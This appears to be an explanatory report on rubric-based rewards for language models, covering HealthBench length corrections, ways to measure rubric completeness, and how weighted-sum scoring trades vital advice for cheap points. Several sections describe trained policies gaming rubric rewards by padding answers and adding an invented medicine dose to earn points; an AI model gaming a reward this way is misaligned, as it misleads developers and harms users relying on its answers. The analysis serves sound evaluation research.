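Making more claims per answer can cancel out most of the benefit of more accurate claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its answers contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

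The 23% figure is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is possible only if at most about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23% increase from 81% gives about 100%. It may instead mean that false claims became 23% less common.

Under that second reading, invented numbers can reproduce the pattern. Suppose the older model makes 20 claims per answer and each has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that an answer contains at least one error is

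$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Each of the newer model's claims has a 3.85% chance of being false, 23% lower than the older model's 5%. If it still made 20 claims per answer, 54% of its answers would contain an error. But if it makes 25 claims, the figure is 62.5%, close to the older model's 64%. The average number of false claims per answer barely changes, from 1.0 to 0.96.

OpenAI's test used conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, so it is harder than typical use. The system card doesn't attribute the extra claims to training on rubrics. Still, the arithmetic applies to any reward that favors additional content. A developer who measures only accuracy per claim could see steady improvement while users encounter errors almost as often as before.

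Counting answers with at least one error is less useful for long reports, because they nearly always contain one. The count also treats a wrong publication date the same as a tenfold overdose.

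## Why do answers grow longer, and does a length penalty help?

When a rubric mostly lists things to include, each extra paragraph may earn points and rarely loses any. The eight surplus paragraphs in answer B to the fever question earned nothing, but the policy has no access to the rubric and could not determine which paragraphs would match a criterion, so writing all of them gave it the highest expected score.

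*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took an untrained model's medical answers and added relevant material that no criterion had asked for. The reward rose by 22.7 points out of 100, about three times the gain from naming a single item on the rubric. Some of the added material presumably met criteria by luck, and the grader may have given unearned credit for the rest. After the model was trained on this reward, its medical answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000.

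### OpenAI's correction for HealthBench

Benchmarks that use rubrics have the same weakness, because a model can raise its score by writing more. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI began to correct its HealthBench scores for length. An answer of 2,000 characters, or about 330 words, gets no adjustment. Each further 500 characters, roughly a paragraph, costs a fixed number of points on a scale of 0 to 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate:

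- 2.99 on HealthBench itself
- 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult questions
- 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, the newer set of clinicians' questions
- 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that physicians agreed on

OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, which control how much a model writes, and assuming that scores change linearly with length. Comparing a model with itself is a sensible way to separate length from ability. By this estimate, padding an answer with one more paragraph adds about 3 points on HealthBench, more than the 2.5 points by which GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 after the correction.

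If a model scores $S$ with answers that average $L$ characters, and the rate is $s$, the adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - s\,\frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters. That is 2,222 over the 2,000-character baseline, so at 2.99 points per 500 characters it lost 13.3 points and ended on 50.9. GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904 characters, lost 5.4 points and ended on 57.7. The correction moves GPT-5.1 from first to last among the five models in the system card.

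This reversal doesn't depend much on the exact rate. GPT-5.1 led by 1.1 points and wrote 1,318 characters more, so any penalty above about 0.42 points per 500 characters would put GPT-5 ahead. OpenAI's rate is seven times that. GPT-5 also led on the other three sets before any correction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) use the same four rates. OpenAI says it doesn't tell the models about the penalty in their prompts. The table gives the HealthBench scores from all three cards.

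| Model | Score | Average length (characters) | Change | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | −5.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | −13.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | −3.9 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | −1.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | −1.9 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | +1.4 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | +1.4 | 58.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored lower than GPT-5 on HealthBench before adjustment, but very slightly higher after it. OpenAI thinks HealthBench scores are close to a ceiling where the remaining differences are noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. On that benchmark, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by about 4 points with or without the adjustment.

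Some of the other rankings are more fragile than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes GPT-5.5 only if the rate is above about 2.55, so an overestimate of 15% would be enough to undo the result. There are two reasons to think the rate could be off by that much:

- The gain from extra text probably shrinks as answers get longer, as in the simple model above in which each added statement is less likely to meet a new criterion. A straight line would then charge too little for the first extra paragraph and too much for the tenth.
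- A more verbose setting adds useful content along with the padding. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when they include valuable information, but the correction removes the average gain from length, whatever caused it.

The rates also come only from OpenAI's models, but the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional for Anthropic's Claude models as well, with Claude Fable 5 at 60.9. If Claude models gain more or less from extra length than OpenAI's do, the correction is wrong for them. The page doesn't list their raw scores or answer lengths, so readers can't tell how much the correction changed the comparison.

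### Is length the fault or a symptom?

OpenAI's correction applies to reported scores. A developer could also build a length penalty into the training reward, and if long answers make rubric-trained models worse, that should recover most of the lost quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on medical rubrics in the usual way, then trained another version with the maximum response length cut from 8,192 tokens to 4,096. (A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters of English on average.) They measured quality with HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were written by physicians and not used in training.

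Answers became 42% shorter, but the physician score barely moved:

| Version of the model | Average length (characters) | HealthBench score | Held-out physician score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Usual rubric training | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Half the response limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Strong penalty for straying from the base model | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

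The shorter limit removed more than half of the extra length but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 points lost. The scores of individual training runs varied by about 2 points, so that gain could be due to chance. The paper concludes that the damage comes with longer answers but that length doesn't cause it.

When the researchers kept the same criteria but changed how the reward combined them, answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 6,800 for the short-limit version, yet the physician score was 36.8. In another test, both kinds of policy had to answer within 2,048 tokens, and a judge without the rubric preferred the one with the changed reward in 83% of the medical pairs on which it reached a clear verdict. So policies with similar length limits can still differ a lot in quality.

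The experiment doesn't rule out length as a cause, though. The researchers call the short-limit version "length-matched", but its answers were still more than twice as long as the base model's. If most of the harm comes from the first few thousand extra characters, which are enough to bury the advice to call an ambulance, cutting an answer from 11,700 characters to 6,800 would do little good. The last row of the table fits this explanation. With a strong penalty for straying from the base model, both answer length and the physician score stayed near their original levels. But that penalty discourages every kind of change, and the model also kept only about a third of its gain on HealthBench, so we can't attribute the steady physician score to shorter answers alone. Weaker versions of the penalty left answers at over 12,000 characters, with physician scores of 26 to 28.

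A policy that learned as much from the rubric as the usual one while writing 3,000-character answers would settle the question, but nobody in this study trained one.

The short-limit run may also have tested a stronger length penalty, not just a lower cap. All the rubric-reward runs had a length penalty that started at 4,096 tokens and grew to half of the maximum reward at the 8,192-token limit. At four characters a token, it started at about 16,000 characters, so an answer of average length after the usual training didn't trigger it. The paper defines the starting point as the response limit minus 4,096 tokens, but doesn't say whether the researchers kept that rule when they halved the limit. If they did, the starting point fell to zero and every token reduced the reward, which would explain why a cap of about 16,000 characters shortened answers that averaged 11,700.

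### Short false answers and long necessary ones

A length penalty can remove padding, but it doesn't target false statements, because they take up no more space than true ones. In the fever example, answer A scores 83.3 and answer B scores 100. If the training reward included a length penalty at the rate OpenAI uses for HealthBench, about 2,800 characters of extra text would cancel that 16.7-point gap. Answer B's eight surplus paragraphs are probably longer than that, so the penalty would put answer A ahead, as a doctor would.

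But the policy can drop the paragraphs and keep everything else. The trimmed answer B then adds only about 200 characters to answer A: a sentence about fluids and a sentence with the made-up dose. It loses about 1 point for the extra length and still beats answer A by 15 points. Training would then favour short answers with made-up doses over short answers without them, because the sentence about fluids gains far more points than the dose loses.

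A length penalty would help even less with the errors that Farrow and colleagues planted in medical answers. They changed as little of each answer as possible, so the penalty would leave most of the tied scores tied. It would also miss many omissions. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", one of the two physician criteria was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care, and shorter answers might well do better on it. The other required the model to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation, and a shortened answer can easily fail it.

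Applied literally, OpenAI's formula rewards an empty answer. Such an answer is 2,000 characters below the baseline, so it would gain 12 points on HealthBench and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.5 scored 31.5. This hardly matters for evaluation, because developers don't submit empty answers. In training, however, a policy that often fails to earn points could learn to give very short answers because they are safer.

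In GRPO training, the 2,000-character baseline cancels out, because it is the same for every answer and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. Only differences in length within the group matter, so the shorter of two equally good answers always gets the higher reward, even if both are already too short. Goel and colleagues instead used a cap, penalizing research plans only above 750 words, so the penalty did not push their policy to shorten a 500-word plan.

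A uniform length penalty is riskiest for people with complicated problems. Suppose a pregnant patient lists eight medicines and asks which are safe, and the rubric has criteria for only the three most dangerous. A good answer needs a paragraph on each medicine. The other five paragraphs wouldn't affect the score without a length penalty, but with one they would lower it by about 15 points. Training would then discourage correct advice that the patient asked for, only because the rubric's author left it out. The penalty makes such omissions more harmful because it discourages whatever the rubric doesn't list, good or bad.

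The right penalty rate also depends on the rubric. If a rubric has 26 equally weighted criteria, about the average in RubricHub, each is worth 3.8 points. At the HealthBench rate, a 640-character explanation cancels those points, so a policy would score higher by leaving out any listed item that takes longer to explain. If a rubric has only two criteria, as is typical in HealthBench Professional, each is worth 50 points, and at that benchmark's own rate a policy could use 17,000 characters to meet one of them without lowering its score. A single rate for a whole training set is therefore too strict for some prompts and too lax for others.

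A developer could set the penalty rate separately for each prompt, but that requires knowing how long a good answer to that prompt should be, and readers disagree about this. In the ASUS study, the surgeons liked the trained model's long answers, while the family doctors wanted the answer first. Two alternatives to a fixed penalty per character are a written criterion against padding and a check on whether each sentence is needed. Both leave the decision to a grader that has read the answer, so in principle they could avoid penalizing the five paragraphs about the other medicines.

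## How can one measure how much of quality a rubric captures?

Researchers use "coverage" for two quantities. In ResearcherBench, the benchmark for research reports, coverage is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that this is identical to the usual rubric score. Elsewhere, coverage means rubric completeness, the share of what matters that the criteria capture. Suppose that six things matter equally in a reply to the parent of the feverish baby. The paediatrician's four criteria capture four of them but miss made-up doses and padding. Answer B meets all four criteria, so it scores 100%, although the rubric is 67% complete.

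Nobody can directly measure how complete a rubric is, because that would take a full list of what matters, and an expert who had such a list would have used it as the rubric. Researchers therefore compare the rubric with a substitute for the full list, such as another expert's list, the wording of the prompt, or someone's overall opinion of the answers. This comparison won't reveal gaps that the substitute shares with the rubric.

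### Matching criteria against an expert's list

The most direct measure is recall against a reference rubric. If $R^\star$ is an expert's list and $C$ is the rubric under test, recall is the share of the expert's criteria that have an equivalent in $C$:

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{\text{number of criteria in } R^\star \text{ that some criterion in } C \text{ matches}}{\text{number of criteria in } R^\star}$$

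Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, applied this to due diligence, the checks lawyers do before a company signs a large deal. Each task had an instruction, a folder of documents and a rubric written by senior practitioners. One criterion requires the executive summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, whose rubrics had 58 to 73 criteria.

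The system used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write criteria without seeing the experts' rubrics. The model went through the documents in several ways: writing criteria freely, working through the contract provisions, following people and companies across documents, and starting from stated facts. It then restored figures and dates missing from its criteria. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria per task, which matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria. A rubric from a single request to the same model matched about 78%. Each new way of searching the documents added 6 to 10 points of recall, while generating more criteria in the old ways added at most 1.5.

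A rubric of 400 criteria is too long for most purposes, so the researchers chose among the criteria by ranking each one by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. They assumed that a point the model repeats is probably important. They then compared this ranking with a selection that used the experts' rubric as an answer key.

| Criteria kept | Recall, chosen without the experts' rubric | Recall, chosen with it |
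|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

With 60 criteria, about as many as the experts wrote, the difference is 52.7 points. Karkehabadi and colleagues call this the coverage-selection gap. It means that most of the missing criteria were in the pool but ranked too low to be selected. Some of the gap is specific to this ranking, which favours similar candidates and so covers the same point several times. Two other methods, in which a language model pruned the list, did even worse. Experts also have to choose, so some omissions in their rubrics may be points they thought of and dropped.

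The 87.6% is probably too high. The four expert rubrics average 62 criteria, so the 44.5% in the first row of the table is about 28 criteria, all matched by just ten candidates. Either the experts repeated themselves a good deal, or GPT-5.6 Sol, which also judged the matches, accepted a broad candidate as equivalent to several specific criteria. No person checked its decisions. Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the expert rubrics reflect practitioners' judgement rather than a single correct list.

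*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written rubrics with the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench and found that the score depended on how a match was defined. The score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the machine's criteria that match one of the physicians'), was around 0.5 out of 1 with an ordinary similarity prompt. It fell as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

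The main problem is that the expert's list may lack the same criterion as the rubric under test, and better matching would not solve this. If the paediatrician's four fever criteria are the reference, a machine-written rubric with the same four has 100% recall and 100% precision. Adding "does not invent a medicine dose" leaves recall at 100% but lowers precision to 80%, even though it is the only one of the five criteria that would catch an invented dose.

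In the *FinAutoRubric* study, three financial analysts chose whether they would rather grade with an expert rubric or a generated one, and each preferred the generated rubrics overall. They rarely chose the expert rubric on the benchmark where the two kinds agreed least. On that benchmark, at least, disagreement with the expert rubric was not a sign of a worse rubric.

### Editing answers to compare two rubrics

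Skalnes and colleagues propose a way to compare rubrics without matching the wording of their criteria. They had three language models each write a rubric for each of 105 HealthBench questions. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, answered the questions and then edited each answer as little as possible to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. If that rubric captured what the physicians wanted, the edited answer should also meet more of the physicians' criteria than the original did.

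Editing answers to satisfy model-generated rubrics mostly did not help them meet the physicians' criteria. After edits to satisfy the rubrics of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answers met a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that they had previously failed. For the other two models, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Edits to satisfy the physicians' criteria also did little to raise scores on the generated rubrics. A complete rubric would contain every valid criterion on the other list, so at least one of the two lists either omits many valid criteria or includes many that don't matter, though the experiment can't determine which.

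Edits in the other direction had a much larger effect. When GPT-5.6 Terra changed its answers to fail every generated criterion, they also failed 55–70% of the physicians' criteria that they had met before. The generated rubrics therefore captured much of what was already good in the answers, but little of what the physicians thought was missing. What was missing matters more for training, because the reward has to favor better answers than the model currently gives.

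However, the edits were deliberately small, and a policy in training can change its whole way of answering. Gunjal and colleagues did raise scores on physicians' criteria by training on machine-written criteria. The test is probably better for measuring how much two lists of criteria overlap than for predicting the results of training.

### Checking the rubric against the prompt

A rubric should at least cover what the user asked for, and checking this doesn't require an expert list. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check in a procedure for writing rubrics. A language model splits the prompt into separate requirements and marks each one as covered, partly covered or uncovered by the rubric. It then writes new criteria for those not fully covered.

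The check added fewer than one criterion on average to rubrics that already had about 24 from earlier steps. Tkachenko and colleagues measured the quality of these rubrics by how similarly the rubrics and expert rubrics ranked answers from eight models. The rank correlation, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.362 both before and after the check.

The next two steps worked from answers instead of the prompt, and they found more:

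- In negative probing, a model writes deliberately weak answers that the rubric might fail to penalize. A reviewer that sees only the task and one answer lists the defects, and any that the rubric doesn't cover become new criteria. This added nearly four criteria per rubric and raised the correlation to 0.388.
- In completeness probing, a model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion. The reviewer, again without the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need. This added almost three criteria and raised the correlation to 0.395.

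Rubrics that covered nearly everything requested in the prompts still lacked six or seven criteria that a reviewer could find by looking at answers. The fever question illustrates why. The parent asks only what to do, and "tells the parent to get urgent medical assessment" covers that request completely. The prompt doesn't mention medicine doses, so splitting it up would not produce a criterion about them.

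Completeness probing is also a low-effort version of Sadler's test for a marking scheme, which checks whether a piece of work can be strong on every criterion and still not be good. The number of defects that a reviewer finds in such answers could measure what the rubric leaves out. But the reviewer is a language model, so it will miss faults that language models tend to miss. Correlation with expert rubrics is an imperfect measure of these steps too, because adding a sound criterion that penalizes a fault the experts never considered can lower the correlation.

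### Asking people to rate the list

One can also ask a person or a model to rate how comprehensive a rubric is. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this for checklists generated in two ways. In the direct method, a model extracted the criteria from the user's instruction. In the candidate-based method, the model was given answers of varying quality and then listed the ways they could fail. The researchers rated both kinds of checklist for 50 instructions, and GPT-4o rated them for 500.

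| Comprehensiveness rating | Direct | Candidate-based |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 50 instructions | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o, 500 instructions | 69.2 | 64.8 |

The researchers rated lists written after seeing answers as more comprehensive, while the model rated them as less comprehensive. The paper reports that the two evaluations agree in direction, which is true of the overall preference but not of comprehensiveness. The comparison used only fifty instructions, from the easier part of the set, so the disagreement could come from the sample as well as from the raters. Training on the lists written after seeing answers gave better results, which favours the researchers' view, but those lists were also more objective and more atomic, which could also explain the results.

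A rater also has to work out what is missing from a list, which its author failed to do. Someone who read only the paediatrician's four fever criteria would probably find them sensible, but would be much more likely to notice that none of them forbids made-up doses after reading answer B.

Raters who look at criteria one at a time cannot detect omissions. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, showed this by damaging 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. GPT-5.5 simulated five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. When the researchers deleted half the criteria, the average vote for the remaining ones held steady. Merging several criteria into one raised a related rating, of how relevant the criteria were, so a developer who tried to maximize that rating would end up with vaguer rubrics.

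Experts can also choose between rubrics, but their choice may not show which one gives better scores. For *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written literature surveys, experts chose among rubrics for judging a survey's outline, content and references. They picked the version tailored to their field 88.6% of the time for content and 71.0% for references. Yet the content scores agreed less well with the experts' judgement of the surveys than the reference scores did.

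Completeness also ignores weights, so a rubric counts as capturing a quality even if the criterion for it is worth almost nothing. Aich and colleagues were able to compare the weights in 48 expert rubrics with the simulated panel's view of what was essential, and in 10 of them the two conflicted. Only real experts could confirm that the weights were wrong, but these conflicts suggest that a measure of completeness should come with a check on the weights.

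### Comparing rubric scores with overall judgements

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric-free judgement to expose omissions. This method doesn't need a list of what matters, but the wording of its instructions can change the result completely.

Ryu and colleagues trained several models with rewards that combine rubric scores with checks on the rest of the answer, and one on overall preference alone. They had a language model compare each trained model's answers with the base model's, once with the judge prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues used and once with a prompt adopted from Rezaei and colleagues. The table gives the results on medical questions and the average length of each model's answers. The base model's answers averaged 2,432 characters.

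| What the reward added or used | Average length (characters) | Win rate, Mahmoud prompt | Win rate, Rezaei prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method the paper proposes | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% | +16.8 |
| Overall preference, no rubric score | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% | +15.4 |
| General checks on each statement | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% | +40.6 |
| Extra criteria written during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% | +50.9 |
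| Extra criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% | +67.9 |

The model in the last row loses to the base model four times out of five under one prompt but wins almost nine times out of ten under the other, moving from fourth place to first among these five. On HealthBench questions, its win rate went from 32.6% to 80.3%.

The differences are largest for the models that write the longest answers. The Mahmoud prompt marks down long lists with errors, and the Rezaei prompt seems to penalize length much less. If so, the gap between a rubric's verdict and a rubric-free verdict depends partly on how much the judge prompt's writer dislikes long answers. Ryu and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that their method is robust, and the method does beat the base model under both prompts.

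They left the model trained on the plain rubric score out of the second comparison because its win rate had already fallen to 3.1% under the Mahmoud prompt. This model is the closest to the one in the original experiment, so we don't know how much of the judges' preference for the base model would remain under a different prompt. The drop in factual correctness is probably more reliable than the overall preference, since the judges rated correctness separately.

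Human judges don't provide a fixed standard either. For *ClinAlign*, three physicians each chose the better of two answers to a medical question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs agrees, so on average, two physicians agreed on about 0.552 + 0.448/3 = 70% of questions. A rubric that disagrees with a physician's choice 30% of the time therefore agrees with that physician about as often as a second physician would, and we shouldn't attribute all of its disagreements to omissions.

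Existing rubrics do worse than that, although on different questions. RubricBench includes pairs of answers with a human preference for one of them. Tkachenko and colleagues scored these answers with rubrics they had generated. When the scores within a pair clearly differed, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in 59.8% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The pairs were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so the rate on ordinary answers is probably higher.

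Skalnes and colleagues found a similar problem with expert-written rubrics. They used physicians' rubrics to compare physicians' answers to HealthBench questions with answers that a model had written to satisfy the rubric of an unrelated question. The physicians' answers scored higher only about 60% of the time. The rubrics may leave out what makes the physicians' answers good, or the physicians may have written brief answers that lacked important content. We can't tell which without a separate judgement of the answers.

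### Why a high correlation doesn't mean a complete rubric

With enough overall ratings from experts, one can calculate the correlation between rubric scores and those ratings. In medical examinations, the correlation between checklist scores and global ratings was 0.76. Such a figure depends heavily on how strongly the listed and unlisted qualities correlate with each other, so it should not be read as the share of quality that the list captures.

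Suppose that true quality is the sum of a listed part and an unlisted part, which vary equally from answer to answer and have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other. The rubric measures the listed part perfectly and ignores the rest, so it captures half of what matters. Its correlation with true quality is then

$$\frac{1+\rho}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

If good answers tend to be good in both respects, with $\rho = 0.6$, the correlation is 0.89 and the rubric looks excellent. If the two parts are unrelated, the correlation is 0.71. If training then teaches the policy to gain listed points at the expense of everything else, so that $\rho$ becomes −0.6, the correlation falls to 0.45 even though the rubric hasn't changed. A developer would therefore need to recalculate it on the policy's own answers as training proceeds.

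### Comparing lists that two experts wrote separately

If two experts each wrote a complete rubric for the same prompt, their lists would be the same apart from the wording. The difference between their lists is therefore a sign of how much each leaves out. No published study seems to measure this for pairs of experts, but several do so with models.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three rubrics for each programming task. The rubrics in the three sets were almost the same length, averaging 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria. But when the researchers scored the same 400 pieces of code, scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated gradings with one rubric. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), model judges that each wrote their own rubric agreed only weakly, with average correlations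 of 0.22 to 0.25. With a standard rubric structure, the average correlation rose to about 0.62. Agreement between judges who use the same rubric is therefore no evidence that the rubric is complete. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

There is a standard way to turn overlap into an estimate of how much is missing. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. Software engineers have used the same method, as *Context Engineering* (2026) describes, to estimate the total number of defects from the reports of two independent reviewers. If one expert writes $n_1$ criteria, another writes $n_2$, and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated number of criteria that matter is

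$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the first expert lists 12 criteria, the second lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The formula gives an estimate of 20 criteria in total, so the first list is an estimated 60% complete. This equals the first list's recall against the second, since it contains 6 of the second list's 10 criteria. Recall against an expert rubric is therefore an estimate of true completeness, but only if the formula's assumptions hold.

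The most important assumption is independence, meaning that a criterion's presence on one list does not make it more likely to be on the other. Experts with the same training break this assumption, because some points are obvious to all of them and others occur to almost none. Suppose 20 criteria matter, and each expert has a 90% chance of listing each of the ten obvious ones and a 10% chance of listing each of the ten obscure ones. Each expert writes 10 criteria on average, and about 8.2 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 12.2, which makes each list look 82% complete when it is 50% complete.

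In Karkehabadi and colleagues' data from two tasks, the single request to GPT-5.6 Sol missed 17.1% of the experts' criteria and the full system missed 10.5%. If these misses had been independent, both lists would have missed about 1.8% of the criteria, but both missed 6.6%. Two tasks are a very small sample, and because the same model wrote both lists, two people might overlap less in what they forget.

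Some of the estimators that software engineers use allow for differences in how easy defects are to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts estimators into four types, according to whether they allow for differences among defects, among reviewers, both or neither. Those that allow for differences among defects need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable results at four. Four physicians per prompt would be far too expensive for a whole training set, but a developer could afford them for a sample of 50 prompts. Even then, the estimate would not include faults that no physician would think to list.

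Experts could instead mark the faults in a trained model's actual answers, where a careful reader has at least some chance of finding each one. Two people may still mark different faults. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) had two people mark errors in the same texts, and their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was only 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under lenient matching. If every mark were a real error and the two had worked independently, the lenient figure would mean that each found about a third of the errors. But much of the mismatch may come from different ideas about what counts as an error, which the formula cannot distinguish from missed errors.

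## Are missing criteria the cause, or the way criteria are added up?

A rubric that lists everything that matters can still produce a poor reward if its aggregation rule, which combines the criteria into a score, lets small things make up for large ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm from rubric training comes from aggregation and how much comes from omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline that remains under a strong grader to penalties missing from the rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) instead argues that the weighted sum is to blame, because it lets a policy that misses the one decision that matters earn the points back with advice that nobody asked for.

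Both groups took their medical rubrics from the model-written collection *RubricHub* (2026), so the source of the rubrics is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### How a weighted sum trades one criterion for another

One of the medical training prompts comes from a patient who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs, 7 for describing whiplash, and 8 for stating that the pain began after a car accident, which the patient had just said. An answer that leaves out the warning signs can more than make up for them by mentioning whiplash and repeating the patient's own story. In general, if $W$ is the total weight, meeting criterion $k$ raises the reward by

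$$\Delta R_k = \frac{w_k}{W}$$

no matter what else the answer contains.

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, removes this guarantee. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and writes a paragraph for each. The paragraph describes what a good answer achieves, and its failure clause states what would make an answer fail. The grader returns one verdict per group. An answer earns the combined weight of a group's criteria only if it achieves everything in the paragraph and the failure clause doesn't apply. For the car accident, the groups are emergency advice (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20).

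Let $W_G$ be the weight of group $G$, and let $f_G$ be 1 if its failure clause applies and 0 otherwise. If the grader applies the rule correctly, meeting criterion $k$ in that group raises the reward by

$$\Delta R_k = \frac{W_G}{W}\,(1-f_G)\prod_{i \in G,\; i \neq k} g_i$$

The product is 1 if the answer meets every other criterion in the group and 0 otherwise. Adding whiplash to an answer that lacks only that cause therefore gains 118 points, half the total, while adding it to an answer that also lacks another possible cause gains nothing.

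### The same criteria under a different rule

To test the idea, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward, three runs each. As in the length experiment, they scored the trained models on HealthBench as a whole and on the 34 held-out physician criteria, which cover areas such as emergency referrals, hedging and asking for missing context.

| Reward | HealthBench score | Held-out physician score | Average length (characters) |
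|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before training | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |

In the third row, which is the cleanest test, the grader read the original criteria unchanged, with an instruction that all the criteria in a group must hold. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, or about a third. In the fourth row, the grader read the whole list and gave the answer one mark from 1 to 10, the method that had also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. This recovered 10.7 points. Halving the response limit had recovered only about one point.

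ProRubric did no better than the single overall mark on the held-out criteria. Its failure clauses contributed 2.3 points on average over three runs, ranging from 0.9 to 4.0. To measure this, the researchers deleted sentences with recognizable failure wording, which probably missed some clauses, so the true contribution may be larger. A version that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale scored 36.3, so they don't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is the best rule. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

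The improvement was larger with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the weighted sum cut the held-out score from 62.5 to 29.5, and ProRubric and the single mark recovered about half of that loss, with scores of 45.8 and 47.6.

These scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote ProRubric's groups. On a set of physician-labelled examples, its agreement with physicians was 0.62, slightly below the physicians' agreement with one another (0.65). Using groups written by a different model changed the result by less than two points, so favouritism towards its own groups is an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect depends on the judge. With GPT-5.6-luna, scores were much lower overall, but word-for-word grouping recovered about 40% of the loss. With the more lenient Doubao-lite, the weighted sum lost only 8.2 points, and the single mark recovered almost all of them.

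### Cheap points and vital advice

The argument against the weighted sum is that it rewards easy additions and penalizes vital omissions too little. The edits to untrained answers that identified the reward's incentives also test both claims. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum, but lowered it by 0.3 under word-for-word grouping and raised it by only 2.2 under ProRubric. So grouping removes most of the reward for easy additions.

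Grouping did much less to penalize missing key advice. Deleting an answer's key advice lowered its score by 0.9 points under the weighted sum and 0.8 under word-for-word grouping. Under ProRubric the score fell by 2.2 points, which isn't much more than the 1.0-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

The second formula may explain this. If an answer misses one criterion in the emergency group, the whole group scores zero, so leaving out the rest of the emergency advice doesn't lower the score further. Suppose that a small model meets each criterion 70% of the time, independently. It would then complete a group of eight criteria only 6% of the time, so most answers would lose little by leaving out more.

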